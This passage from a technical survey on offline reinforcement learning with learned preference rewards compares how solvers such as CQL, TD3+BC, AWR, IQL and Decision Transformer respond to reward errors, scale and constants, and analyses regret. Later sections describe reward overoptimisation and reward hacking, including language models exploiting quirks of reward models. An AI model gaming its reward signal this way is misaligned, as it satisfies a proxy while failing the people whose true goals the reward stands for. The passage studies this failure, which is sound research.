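TD3+BC leaves the Q-function alone and restrains the policy. Its target for the Q-function, written out in *SelfBC* (2024), is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s') + \epsilon\big),$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the single action that the policy outputs, $\epsilon$ is a little random noise, and the minimum runs over two separately trained networks. The relabelled reward enters through $r$. As in CQL, the next action comes from the policy, so the target can contain the value of an unrecorded action. The minimum and the noise reduce overestimation, but both come from the online algorithm TD3.

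Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted TD3 to fixed datasets by adding an imitation term to the policy's objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2\Big].$$

The first part rewards actions with high Q-values, and the second penalises the distance to the recorded action. With actions between −1 and 1, the second part is at most 4, while the size of $Q$ depends on the scale of the reward. Fujimoto and Gu therefore divide by the average absolute Q-value:

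$$\lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{mean}\,|Q(s,a)|}.$$

Doubling every reward doubles $Q$ and its average, so $\lambda Q$ stays the same. The reward scale, which the preference labels do not determine, therefore has little effect on this solver.

The same division makes TD3+BC sensitive to a constant added to the rewards. If the Q-values average 10 and $Q$ rises by 4 for each unit that the action increases, then $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the objective is highest at an action $\lambda \times 4 / 2 = 0.5$ above the recorded average. At a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises all Q-values by about 100 and leaves the slope at 4. The average becomes 110, $\lambda$ falls to 0.023, and the policy moves only 0.05 away from the recorded average. Subtracting 0.09 from every original reward instead lowers the average Q-value to about 1, which raises $\lambda$ to 2.5 and moves the policy to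 the edge of the allowed range.

So even on HalfCheetah, where adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy, it can make TD3+BC do little more than imitate the data, or leave it almost free to depart from the data. In the example, adding 1 has the same effect as cutting the coefficient from 2.5 to 0.23. Fujimoto and Gu found almost no difference between coefficients of 2 and 3, but performance on some tasks began to fall at 1 and at 4. They ran these tests with the benchmark's true rewards, so they didn't have to deal with an arbitrary constant.

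A nonzero constant reward gives a flat Q-function with a large average, so the policy imitates the data. When the reward is zero everywhere, the true Q-values are also zero, and the learned $Q$ contains only the network's errors. Dividing by their average size scales these errors up to the usual strength of Q-values, so the policy combines imitation with noise.

### Advantage-weighted regression

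AWR avoids the problem of unrecorded actions by training the policy only on recorded ones. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, designed it for online use, with a memory of past trajectories, and also applied it to static datasets. It consists of two regressions:

1. Fit a value function $V(s)$ to the returns $R$ that followed each state in the data.
2. Train the policy to imitate each recorded action with the weight $e^{(R - V(s))/\beta}$.

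The difference $R - V(s)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better things went after this action than they usually did from this state. The temperature $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights respond to it. The reward enters through $R$ in both steps, and no step evaluates an unrecorded action. If the returns carry no luck, the exact solution is

$$\pi(a|s) \propto b(a|s)\, e^{(R - V(s))/\beta}.$$

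In the example with A and B, AWR with a temperature of 1/3 raises B's share from 10% in the data to 21% under the learned rewards, whereas the true rewards would have lowered it to 6%. AWR therefore makes the overrated action more likely but does not switch to it entirely. The rarer an action is in the data, the higher its reward must be for AWR to make it common.

The scale of the rewards matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature. With doubled rewards, B's share is 40%, and at ten times the original scale it would be nearly 100%. Weights that large can also destabilise training, so Peng and colleagues cap them.

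When every reward is zero, all returns and advantages are zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes behavioural cloning, which imitates the dataset. A nonzero constant may not give the same result. Suppose every reward is 1 in a 1,000-step HalfCheetah run and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted rewards recorded after step 100 add up to about 100, while those after step 950 add up to 39. The same posture can occur at both times, and AWR would then imitate the earlier action more strongly even though every action earns the same reward. Adding a predicted value at the time limit removes this effect.

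Scale also interacts with luck. Take the earlier gamble between a risky and a safe action, and let the returns be 1 for the good state (10% of risky attempts), −1 for the bad state and 0 for the safe action. The average weight of the risky action, relative to the safe one, is

$$0.1\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.9\,e^{-1/\beta}.$$

At a temperature of 1, this ratio is 0.60, and AWR shifts towards the safe action. If every reward triples, the ratio becomes 2.05 and AWR shifts towards the risky action, because the exponential gives the rare success a very large weight. This happens even though the rewards contain no error. Peng and colleagues usually replace the raw return with a blend of recorded rewards and predicted values. The blend varies less but still depends on which next state happened to follow.

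### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, keep AWR's way of training the policy and change where the advantage comes from. IQL has three losses, all on recorded actions:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_V &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big],\\
L_Q &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],\\
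L_\pi &= -\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}\,\log \pi(a|s)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The reward appears in the second loss, which trains $Q$. The first loss, which trains $V$, makes this a form of Q-learning. It weights an error by $\tau$ when the Q-value lies above $V$ and by $1 - \tau$ when it lies below. At $\tau = 0.5$, the errors count equally and $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. A larger $\tau$ moves $V$ towards the values of the better actions. This $V$ is called an expectile, and it approaches the highest value among recorded actions as $\tau$ approaches 1. The target for $Q$ can then use $V(s')$ in place of the maximum over all actions, so training never needs the value of an unrecorded action.

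With learned values of 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and the same frequencies as before, $V$ is 0.53 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.56 at 0.7, 0.65 at 0.9 and 0.78 at 0.99. So B, the overrated action, raises the state's value even though it is rare, and raises it more as $\tau$ increases. This value then enters the targets of earlier states. In CQL, the penalty would have lowered B's value first.

Kostrikov and colleagues explain that they need both $V$ and $Q$ because taking an expectile of the target directly would favor lucky transitions as well as good actions. In IQL, $Q$ averages over the next states that followed an action, and the expectile compares only actions. If the data contain enough trials of the gamble, $Q$ for the risky action is therefore −0.8, and that action gets less weight than the safe one at any temperature.

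"Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning" also shows what AWR loses by using the behaviour policy's returns. Its test dataset contained one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random moves in a U-shaped maze, with a reward of 10 at the goal. A one-step method, which like AWR evaluates the behaviour policy, gave values that fell almost to zero a short distance from the goal. IQL at $\tau = 0.95$ propagated the value back to the start. This matters for stitching, because a trajectory with a good first half may end badly in the data.

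When episodes have a fixed length, scaling the rewards scales $Q$ and $V$ by the same factor, and adding a constant shifts both by the same amount. Only the policy loss is sensitive to reward scale, in the same way as AWR's. Kostrikov and colleagues use a temperature of 1/3 for the running and hopping robots, 1/10 for AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) and 2 for the robot hand and the kitchen arm, and cap the weights at 100. These settings only make sense for rewards of a known size.

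For the running and hopping robots, IQL divides every reward by the difference in return between the best and worst trajectories in the dataset. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that leaving out reward normalisation cut IQL's total score by 17.2%, the largest drop from any of five harmful changes to the implementation. That test used the benchmark's rewards. In the two-stage pipeline, the divisor has to come from the learned rewards, so any scale factor in them cancels. But if the learned returns hardly differ between trajectories, the divisor is close to zero and the division magnifies noise.

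For AntMaze, Kostrikov and colleagues subtract 1 from each reward, so that every step before the goal has a reward of -1. If reaching the goal ends the episode, this also changes the differences in value between states. At a discount factor of 0.99, the value of being 10 steps from the goal is 0.087 higher than that of being 20 steps away under the original reward, and 8.7 higher after the subtraction. When an episode can end early, subtracting a constant can therefore have the same effect as multiplying the reward by 100.

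With a zero reward, the exact solution has $Q = V = 0$ everywhere, so IQL also reduces to behavioural cloning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from IQL that a policy can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions.

The finished policy can still output an action that isn't in the data. Kostrikov and colleagues use a bell-shaped distribution over actions, and if the data contain a sharp left turn and a sharp right turn, its centre may lie between them. Some implementations change the policy step. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes training the policy instead with an objective like that of TD3+BC, which evaluates $Q$ at the policy's own actions.

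### Decision Transformer

Decision Transformer has no value function. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treat a trajectory as a sequence and train a transformer to predict each recorded action from the recent states, the recent actions and the return-to-go:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

If the last three rewards of a trajectory are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the returns-to-go at those steps are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. The loss is the prediction error on the recorded action, so the reward is only an input. To run the policy, a user chooses a target return and supplies it as the first return-to-go. After each step, the program subtracts the latest reward from the target and predicts the next action.

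Chen and colleagues illustrate this with shortest paths through a small graph. The reward is −1 for each step spent away from the goal, and the training data are random walks. When conditioned on the highest possible return at each node, Decision Transformer produced optimal paths, although no expert had demonstrated them. They also compared Decision Transformer with behavioural cloning on only the best 10% to 40% of the data. It was usually competitive with the best of these cloned policies, so part of its performance may come from picking out the better trajectories.

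Decision Transformer needs the reward both during training and while the policy runs, when it uses the reward to update its target return. CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and AWR need it only during training. Because the simulator's true reward would be in the wrong units, the learned reward model has to run alongside the policy, where it scores states that may look unlike its training data. The user also has to choose an initial target return in the units of the learned reward, for example the highest relabelled return in the dataset.

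If the target changes with the rewards, doubling every reward only changes the size of an input. Adding a constant to every reward changes that input by an amount proportional to the number of steps left. This carries no new information when all episodes have the same length, because the model also receives the step number. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that only the latest return-to-go should affect the predicted action and that feeding in the whole sequence can hurt performance, so their version supplies only the latest one.

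Asking for a high return does not separate skill from luck. In the gamble, every recording with a return of 1 began with the risky action, so a model that has learned this pattern will choose that action when the target is 1, and its average return will be −0.8.

With a zero reward, the return-to-go is always zero and the model imitates the data. With a positive constant reward on Hopper, the return-to-go is proportional to the number of steps left before the fall, so a high target conditions the model on behaviour from the runs that lasted longest. With a negative constant, the runs that fell soonest have the highest returns.

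### The solvers compared

The comparison below assumes fixed-length episodes, because adding a constant to every reward can affect any solver when episodes can end early. Fujimoto and Gu note that Fisher-BRC, an alternative to CQL, adds a constant bonus to every reward.

Training on an uninformative reward is also a practical test of how much of a policy's score comes from the data and the solver. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports this test for several solvers, including CQL, IQL and Decision Transformer.

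| Solver | Where the reward enters | Evaluates unrecorded actions? | Every reward doubled | Constant added to every reward | Same reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | target for $Q$ | yes, in the target and the penalty | penalty counts for less | no effect | imitates the data |
| TD3+BC | target for $Q$ | yes, in the target and the policy step | cancels in the policy step | strengthens or weakens imitation | imitates the data, with added noise if the reward is zero |
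| AWR | recorded return | no | same as halving the temperature | no effect if the return includes a value at the time limit | imitates the data if the reward is zero, otherwise as for an added constant |
| IQL | target for $Q$ | no | same as halving the temperature, unless the rewards are normalised | no effect | imitates the data |
| Decision Transformer | return-to-go, as an input | no | little effect if the target return doubles too | little effect if the target return is adjusted | imitates the data |

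## How does an error in the reward become a worse policy?

The offline reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high return under the learned reward, but the policy is evaluated under the true reward. An error in the learned reward does harm only if it overrates behaviour that the trained policy then adopts, or underrates behaviour that the best policy would have needed. A reward model's overall accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of how good the resulting policy will be.

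### Three terms

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return under the learned reward, both in the real environment. Write $\pi^*$ for the policy with the highest true return and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the solver produces. The suboptimality of $\hat\pi$ is the true return it gives up, $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$. Adding and subtracting the two learned returns splits it into three terms:

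$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first term is how much the reward model underestimates the reward along the truly best policy's path. The middle term is how much less learned reward the learned policy collects than the truly best policy, and it includes the effects of missing data, poor value estimates and too much pessimism. It is negative whenever the learned policy collects more learned reward than the truly best policy. The last term is how much the model overestimates the reward along the learned policy's path.

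In the earlier example, action A is worth 0.5 and action B is worth 0.3, but the reward model gives B 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating A forever returns 50 under both rewards, while repeating B forever returns 30 under the true reward and 80 under the learned reward. If the solver selects B, the three terms are 0, −30 and 50, and the loss is 20. If pessimism makes it select A, all three terms are zero, although A's learned return is 30 lower than B's.

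Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), write a return as the average reward over the state-action pairs that a policy visits, with later visits counting for less. In that form, with $e = \hat r - r$ for the reward model's error, the first and last terms combine into

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e]\Big).$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over one policy's visits. Published guarantees often separate the reward similarly. For example, *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bounds a reward term on its own, and this bound shrinks as the number of preferences grows.

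### What an error of 0.05 can cost

Suppose the error never exceeds $\epsilon$ in either direction. The learned policy's average error is then at most $\epsilon$, and the best policy's is at least $-\epsilon$. A solver that finds the best policy for the learned reward has no positive shortfall, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. A reward error of up to 0.05 per step can leave the policy's return as much as $2 \times 0.05 / 0.01 = 10$ below optimal. If the solver's policy is also 3 below optimal on the learned reward, the total loss can reach 13.

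A simple example reaches the limit. One gait truly earns 0.50 per step and another 0.40. The model's estimate is 0.05 too low for the first and 0.05 too high for the second, so both get 0.45, and the solver may pick the worse one. It then loses 0.10 at every step, or 10 in total. A discount factor closer to 1 makes the loss larger, but the highest possible return grows at the same rate, so the loss stays at 10% of it.

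### Errors that cost nothing

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the model underrates the best path and overrates some other path, both by the full amount. Many errors don't follow this pattern. If the model adds the same constant to every reward and no episode ends early, both averages in the formula rise by that constant and their difference is unchanged. Only the range of the error matters, so one can replace $2\epsilon$ by the largest error minus the smallest. If all of a model's errors lie between 0.30 and 0.34, the first bound on the loss is 68 and the bound based on the range is 4.

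Errors can even vary widely from step to step without doing harm. Assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, and let the learned reward be

$$\hat r = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a trajectory, the potential $\Phi$ added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$. Reward designers use this cancellation in potential-based shaping to guide a learner without changing which policy is best.

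A reward model for HalfCheetah might wrongly respond to the position of the robot's head, with a potential of 5 when the head is up and 0 when it is down. Raising the head then earns an undeserved 4.95, but each later step with the head up deducts 0.05, and these deductions have a discounted total of 4.95, which cancels the gain. If the robot lowers its head at some point, it receives a penalty of 5 and the deductions stop, so the discounted total is still zero. With single-step errors as large as 5, the bound would allow a loss of 1,000, although the most a policy could lose is 100, and an exact solver loses nothing. In tasks where episodes can end early, the errors cancel only if the potential is zero once the episode is over.

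Adding a constant to every reward can change the policy a trained network learns, even when it would not change the policy from an exact solution. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) added constants to the rewards of offline datasets and trained CQL and BCQ, an early solver that restricts the policy to actions resembling the recorded ones. A positive constant improved learning in all of these experiments and a negative one hurt it. The paper's explanation is that a network's initial value estimates do not depend on the rewards, so after a positive shift they are low compared with the correct values, and the estimates for actions that the data never correct stay low. At least one of the tests used Hopper, where episodes can end early, so the constant may also have changed the task.

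### Why average error on the dataset misleads

A reward model's average error on recorded data is the obvious check, but it can mislead because the dataset reflects the behaviour policy, while the formula averages the error over the visits of $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Suppose a model is exact on 99% of the transitions and overrates the remaining 1% by 0.5, so its average error is 0.005. If the solver's policy spends all its time in that 1%, the average error over its visits is 0.5, and at a discount factor of 0.99 its return is overrated by 50. Conversely, a model may be very wrong about a HalfCheetah lying on its back, but if neither policy ever ends up there, the error raises only the average on the dataset.

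How much a policy can magnify the error depends on how far it strays from the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] \le \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[e] + \mathrm{sd}_{\mathcal D}(e)\,\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_{\mathcal D}(e)$ is the standard deviation of the error over the dataset. The $\chi^2$ is the Pearson chi-squared divergence that appeared in CQL's penalty, now computed over visits to state-action pairs. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.05 and $\chi^2$ is 99, and the right side comes to exactly 0.5.

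Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result for a reward that correlates with the true one under some base policy. Maximising that reward minus a suitable $\chi^2$ penalty guarantees a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the base policy. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. Their experiments use online training, and they leave offline algorithms to future work.

CQL's penalty is a weaker safeguard because it compares actions one state at a time. A policy that departs from the recorded behaviour at 1% of steps has a 63% chance of departing at least once in a hundred steps, and it may then be in states that no labeller saw.

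### A stitched path through overrated steps

Tu and colleagues give a small example in which the reward model agrees with every label, but the solver still picks the wrong path. A program starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$, passes through $s_3$ or $s_4$, and finishes in $s_5$ or $s_6$. Each transition has a true reward and a learned one.

| Transition | True reward | Learned reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
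| $s_1 \to s_3$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $s_3 \to s_5$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $s_1 \to s_4$ | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| $s_2 \to s_4$ | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| $s_4 \to s_5$ | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| $s_4 \to s_6$ | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The dataset holds four trajectories. A fifth path exists that nobody recorded.

| Path | In the dataset? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1, s_3, s_5$ | yes | 4 | 4 |
| $s_1, s_4, s_6$ | yes | 2 | 3 |
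| $s_2, s_4, s_5$ | yes | 4.5 | 5 |
| $s_2, s_4, s_6$ | yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| $s_1, s_4, s_5$ | no | 3 | 4.5 |

Two of the four preference labels rank $s_1, s_3, s_5$ above $s_1, s_4, s_6$ and above $s_2, s_4, s_6$. The other two rank $s_2, s_4, s_5$ above $s_1, s_4, s_6$ and above $s_1, s_3, s_5$. The learned returns satisfy all four labels. However, a solver that starts from $s_1$ and maximises the learned return takes the stitched path $s_1, s_4, s_5$, which has a learned return of 4.5 but a true return of 3. The recorded path through $s_3$ is the best path, with a true return of 4. In the decomposition, the first term is 0 because the best path is not underrated, the second is −0.5 because the stitched path has a higher learned return than the best path, and the third is 1.5 because the stitched path is overrated by that amount. The terms add up to the loss of 1.

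On the recorded path $s_2, s_4, s_5$, the model underrates the first step by 0.5 and overrates the second by 1, so the first error cancels half of the second within the trajectory that people judged. Stitching removes this cancellation by keeping the overrated second step and replacing the underrated first step with another overrated one. Labels on whole trajectories constrain the sums of rewards along those trajectories, but a solver that recombines steps needs the reward for each step to be accurate.

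Comparing single steps could have exposed the problem. The true reward is 2.5 for the step from $s_2$ to $s_4$ and 2 for the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$, but the model assigns them 2 and 3. Nobody could have shown a labeller the stitched path, because no recording of it exists.

Tu and colleagues chose the learned rewards by hand, so their example proves that the failure is possible without indicating how often it happens. They say such errors are common when a small set of labels has to cover a large dataset.

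### What the solver's pessimism covers

Offline solvers are supposed to guard against unjustified optimism, but the optimism they guard against is about actions. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the general form of a conservative method:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\mathcal D}(\pi) - \alpha\, D(\pi, \pi_\beta).$$

Here $J_{\mathcal D}$ is the return in the environment that the recorded transitions imply, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, and $D$ measures the distance between the two policies. After relabelling, $J_{\mathcal D}$ is computed with the learned reward, and the expression has no term for uncertainty about that reward.

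In the example, both steps of the stitched path are in the data. Half of the trajectories that start in $s_1$ go to $s_4$, and one of the three that pass through $s_4$ goes on to $s_5$. Under CQL, with a comparison distribution that splits evenly between the two actions in each state, the penalty does not change the value of the step to $s_4$ and lowers the value of the step to $s_5$ by $0.5\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the stitched path is valued at 4.45 and the better path at 4. The coefficient $\alpha$ would have to exceed 1 to reverse the order.

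For IQL, the result depends on the expectile $\tau$. The recorded actions in $s_4$ have learned values of 3 (once) and 1.5 (twice). At $\tau = 0.7$, the value of $s_4$ is 2.31, so going there from $s_1$ is worth 3.81 and the policy leans towards $s_3$. At $\tau = 0.9$, the value of $s_4$ is 2.73, so going there is worth 4.23 and the policy leans towards the stitched path. The policy switches between the two at $\tau = 0.8$. A lower expectile helps here because it gives more weight to the lower-valued actions in $s_4$ and less to the highest-valued one. If all the learned rewards were correct, the same effect would steer the policy away from the best path.

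Decision Transformer avoids the error. Given a target of 4, the highest learned return recorded from $s_1$, it imitates the trajectory that achieved that return and goes to $s_3$. Tu and colleagues see this tendency not to stitch trajectories, normally a weakness, as a safeguard when the reward is unreliable, and they built a method on it.

A solver's penalty also does not account for uncertainty in the learned reward. The penalty depends on how often an action occurs in the full offline dataset, whereas confidence in the reward depends on how often similar behaviour occurs in the labelled pairs. A hundred pairs of 100-step segments contain at most 20,000 transitions, or 2% of a dataset with a million. If a certain kind of stride occurs thousands of times in the dataset but never in a labelled segment, CQL treats the stride as well supported even though its learned reward is a guess.

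### Low training error and high regret

A reward model can be almost perfect on average and still lead to a terrible policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy truly earns 0.9 per step. Some bad policy earns nothing, and the state-action pairs it visits make up 0.1% of the dataset. Now let the learned reward be exact everywhere except on those pairs, where it is 1. The average error over the dataset is 0.001. A solver that maximises the learned return will choose the bad policy and lose 90 out of a possible 100. (Regret is another word for this loss.)

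Three conditions have to hold. The bad policy must be able to remain among rare pairs, the reward model must be wrong on them, and the solver's pessimism must be too weak to outweigh the overrated reward. Better coverage removes the first. If every pair makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, an average absolute error of $\delta$ cannot hide an error above $\delta/p$ anywhere, and the worst-case bound becomes

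$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\delta}{p\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

So low error guarantees low regret if it is low enough for the data's coverage, but the error must be very low. With 10,000 equally common pairs and a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing regret below 10 requires an average error below 0.000005. For a robot whose posture varies continuously, no positive $p$ exists, so there is no guarantee.

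Label accuracy is an even weaker check than reward error. In Gao and colleagues' gamble, a network with perfect label accuracy often overrated the risky action. *CriticHack* (2026) found a related failure in robotics, with reward models that score video. Evaluations of these models can hide errors on the subset of behaviour that optimisation amplifies. The paper also cites reports that RoboReward, a general-purpose reward model for robots, gave credit to robots that had handled the wrong object.

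Offline experiments with standard solvers have mostly shown the reverse mismatch, where the learned reward looks poor on the data but the policy is fine. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) trained two reward models on existing preference labels, computed the correlation between learned and true rewards over each full dataset, and then ran IQL with eight random seeds. The models were the Preference Transformer and their own SARA, which rewards behaviour for its similarity to a learned summary of the preferred clips. Scores are normalised.

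| Dataset | Transformer, correlation | Transformer, score | SARA, correlation | SARA, score | True reward, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 0.04 | 74.5 | 0.39 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | −0.09 | 89.6 | 0.55 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 0.34 | 74.4 | 0.73 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.50 | 109.7 | 0.84 | 108.4 | 107.6 |
| Kitchen, partial | 0.22 | 59.5 | 0.39 | 64.8 | 44.9 |
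| Kitchen, mixed | 0.01 | 53.3 | 0.06 | 50.5 | 54.0 |

On the Hopper medium-expert data, the transformer's reward has a slightly negative correlation with the true reward, yet the policy trained on it scores higher than the one trained on the true reward. The standard deviations across seeds are 28 and 45 points, so the higher score may well be luck, but there is no sign that the learned reward made the policy worse. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that rewards learned from good labels on expert-heavy data can guide learning better than the benchmark's reward does.

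Using correlation as the measure may be part of the explanation. Potential-based shaping can push the correlation towards zero without changing the best policy. Correlation also ignores any constant added to the rewards, but on Hopper such a constant can determine whether falling gives a higher return. When Rajaram and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels for the Hopper medium-replay data, the transformer's correlation fell only from 0.04 to 0.03, while its score dropped from 74.5 to 49.8.

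A reward model's accuracy on new labels is a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty while choosing which pairs to label. The experiments used 12 D4RL datasets, with 60 synthetic labels for each and segments of 50 steps. The reward models differed in the likelihood they assigned to held-out labels. But after the datasets were relabelled with the learned rewards and IQL was trained for a million steps, the policies from all five methods performed about equally well, matching policies trained on the true reward or falling slightly below them. Either the reward models differed only in situations the policies never reached, or reward errors generally have little effect on policies trained on these datasets.

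### Reward overoptimisation

A solver can also over-optimise a reward that is accurate enough for limited optimisation. The learned return then keeps rising while the true return levels off or falls, which researchers call reward overoptimisation.

An error in the reward can produce a worse policy even when the solver only reweights recorded actions, as advantage-weighted regression (AWR) does. In AWR, a lower temperature means stronger optimisation. Suppose a state has three actions. The first makes up 80% of the data and is worth 0.5, and the second makes up 19.9% and is worth 0.8. The third makes up only 0.1% and is worth 0.1, but the reward model gives it 1.0. The model is exact on the other two, so its average error over the data is only 0.0009.

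| Temperature | Share of the overrated action | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 0.1% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.3% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1/10 | 3% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 1/20 | 21% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 1/50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.11 |

At first the policy shifts towards the better action, and both columns rise. Further down the table, the policy shifts towards the overrated action, and the true reward falls. The learned reward doesn't show where this decline begins, and offline nobody can measure the true reward to find out. Preference labels leave the scale of the reward largely undetermined, and a larger scale would have the same effect as a lower temperature.

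The best-known measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained policies against reward models of several sizes and scored the results with a separate reference model that stood in for human judgement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the reward model's score and the reference model's score as a measure of how far the policy has exploited quirks of the reward model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao and colleagues found that enough optimisation can lower the reference score.

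Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in control tasks. In a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers, the true reward was based on total commute time and the stand-in on average speed. Under ordinary driving, the two were correlated. When RL maximised average speed, the correlation broke down, and commutes became worse than under the original driving policy. The same happened to the correlation in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-glucose control. They call it reward hacking only when the true return falls below that of the base policy. By that standard, the policy in the table is only overoptimised at a temperature of 1/20 but is reward hacking at 1/50.

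*OPRIDE* (2026) argues that overestimated rewards inflate the value function and so worsen the policy, and that this danger is greater than usual in offline preference learning because preference labels are binary and sparse. Its remedy is to discount distant rewards more heavily where value estimates vary most.

Conservative offline training may not protect a policy from reward errors if training later continues online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained a language model offline on preference pairs at three levels of conservatism. It then trained each version online against three learned reward models and tracked true accuracy on school mathematics problems. The most conservative version exploited the reward models fastest. Its answers had become less varied, and although they stayed close to the reward models' training data, the reward models' scores for them differed more. A robot policy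 may behave differently, and the two-stage pipeline has no online phase. But many groups use offline RL as a starting point for further training, and a reward model that did no harm under a strict penalty can cause harm once the penalty is removed.

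## When does a wrong reward still give a good policy?

Under the worst-case bound, a policy trained on a reward that is wrong at every step could lose its entire return. In experiments, however, offline solvers have often learned good policies from rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the exact opposite of the true ones. This happens when the solver keeps the policy within the recorded behaviour and nearly every policy that stays within it performs well. Some benchmarks are therefore poor tests of a learned reward.

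### Constant rewards

To test which D4RL tasks need a reward at all, Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained AWR, CQL and two other algorithms on the result. The table gives true returns rather than normalised scores, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Solver | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
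|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | AWR | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | CQL | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah medium | AWR | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah medium | CQL | 5,547 | 5,130 | 5,037 | −286 |
| Maze2D, small maze | AWR | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze2D, small maze | CQL | 83 | 46 | 38 | 50 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | AWR | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
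| Maze2D, medium maze | CQL | 108 | 34 | 20 | 45 |

On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, AWR lost at most 7% of its return without the reward, while CQL did worse than a random policy. AWR with zero rewards is behavioural cloning, so imitation alone gives a return of about 3,830 on this dataset. The true reward added only about 300 to AWR's return, but far more to CQL's.

In the Maze2D tasks, both solvers needed the reward. The data come from a ball travelling between random goals, but the policy is tested on reaching one particular place. A policy that imitates the data therefore wanders, and in the medium maze it scored below a random policy.

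Shin and colleagues point out that a positive constant reward makes AWR favour longer runs when episodes can end early, and their results are consistent with this. On all five Hopper datasets, AWR did better with a constant reward set to the average than with one set to zero. On HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length, neither was consistently better.

They conclude that datasets of purely expert behaviour need no reward, because a trivial one often gives expert performance. On the HalfCheetah expert data, however, AWR earned 468 with the true reward and 493 with zero reward, compared with about 4,000 on the medium data. The reward made no difference there because AWR did badly with either reward.

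### Zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 16,000 training runs. They used five solvers, CQL, IQL, Decision Transformer, ATAC and PSPI. The last two train the policy against an unfavourable value function that still roughly fits the data. They trained each solver on the true reward and on three wrong ones: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They did this on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another simulated benchmark.

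ATAC gave some of the most striking results. The table compares its normalised scores, averaged over ten random seeds, with those of behavioural cloning.

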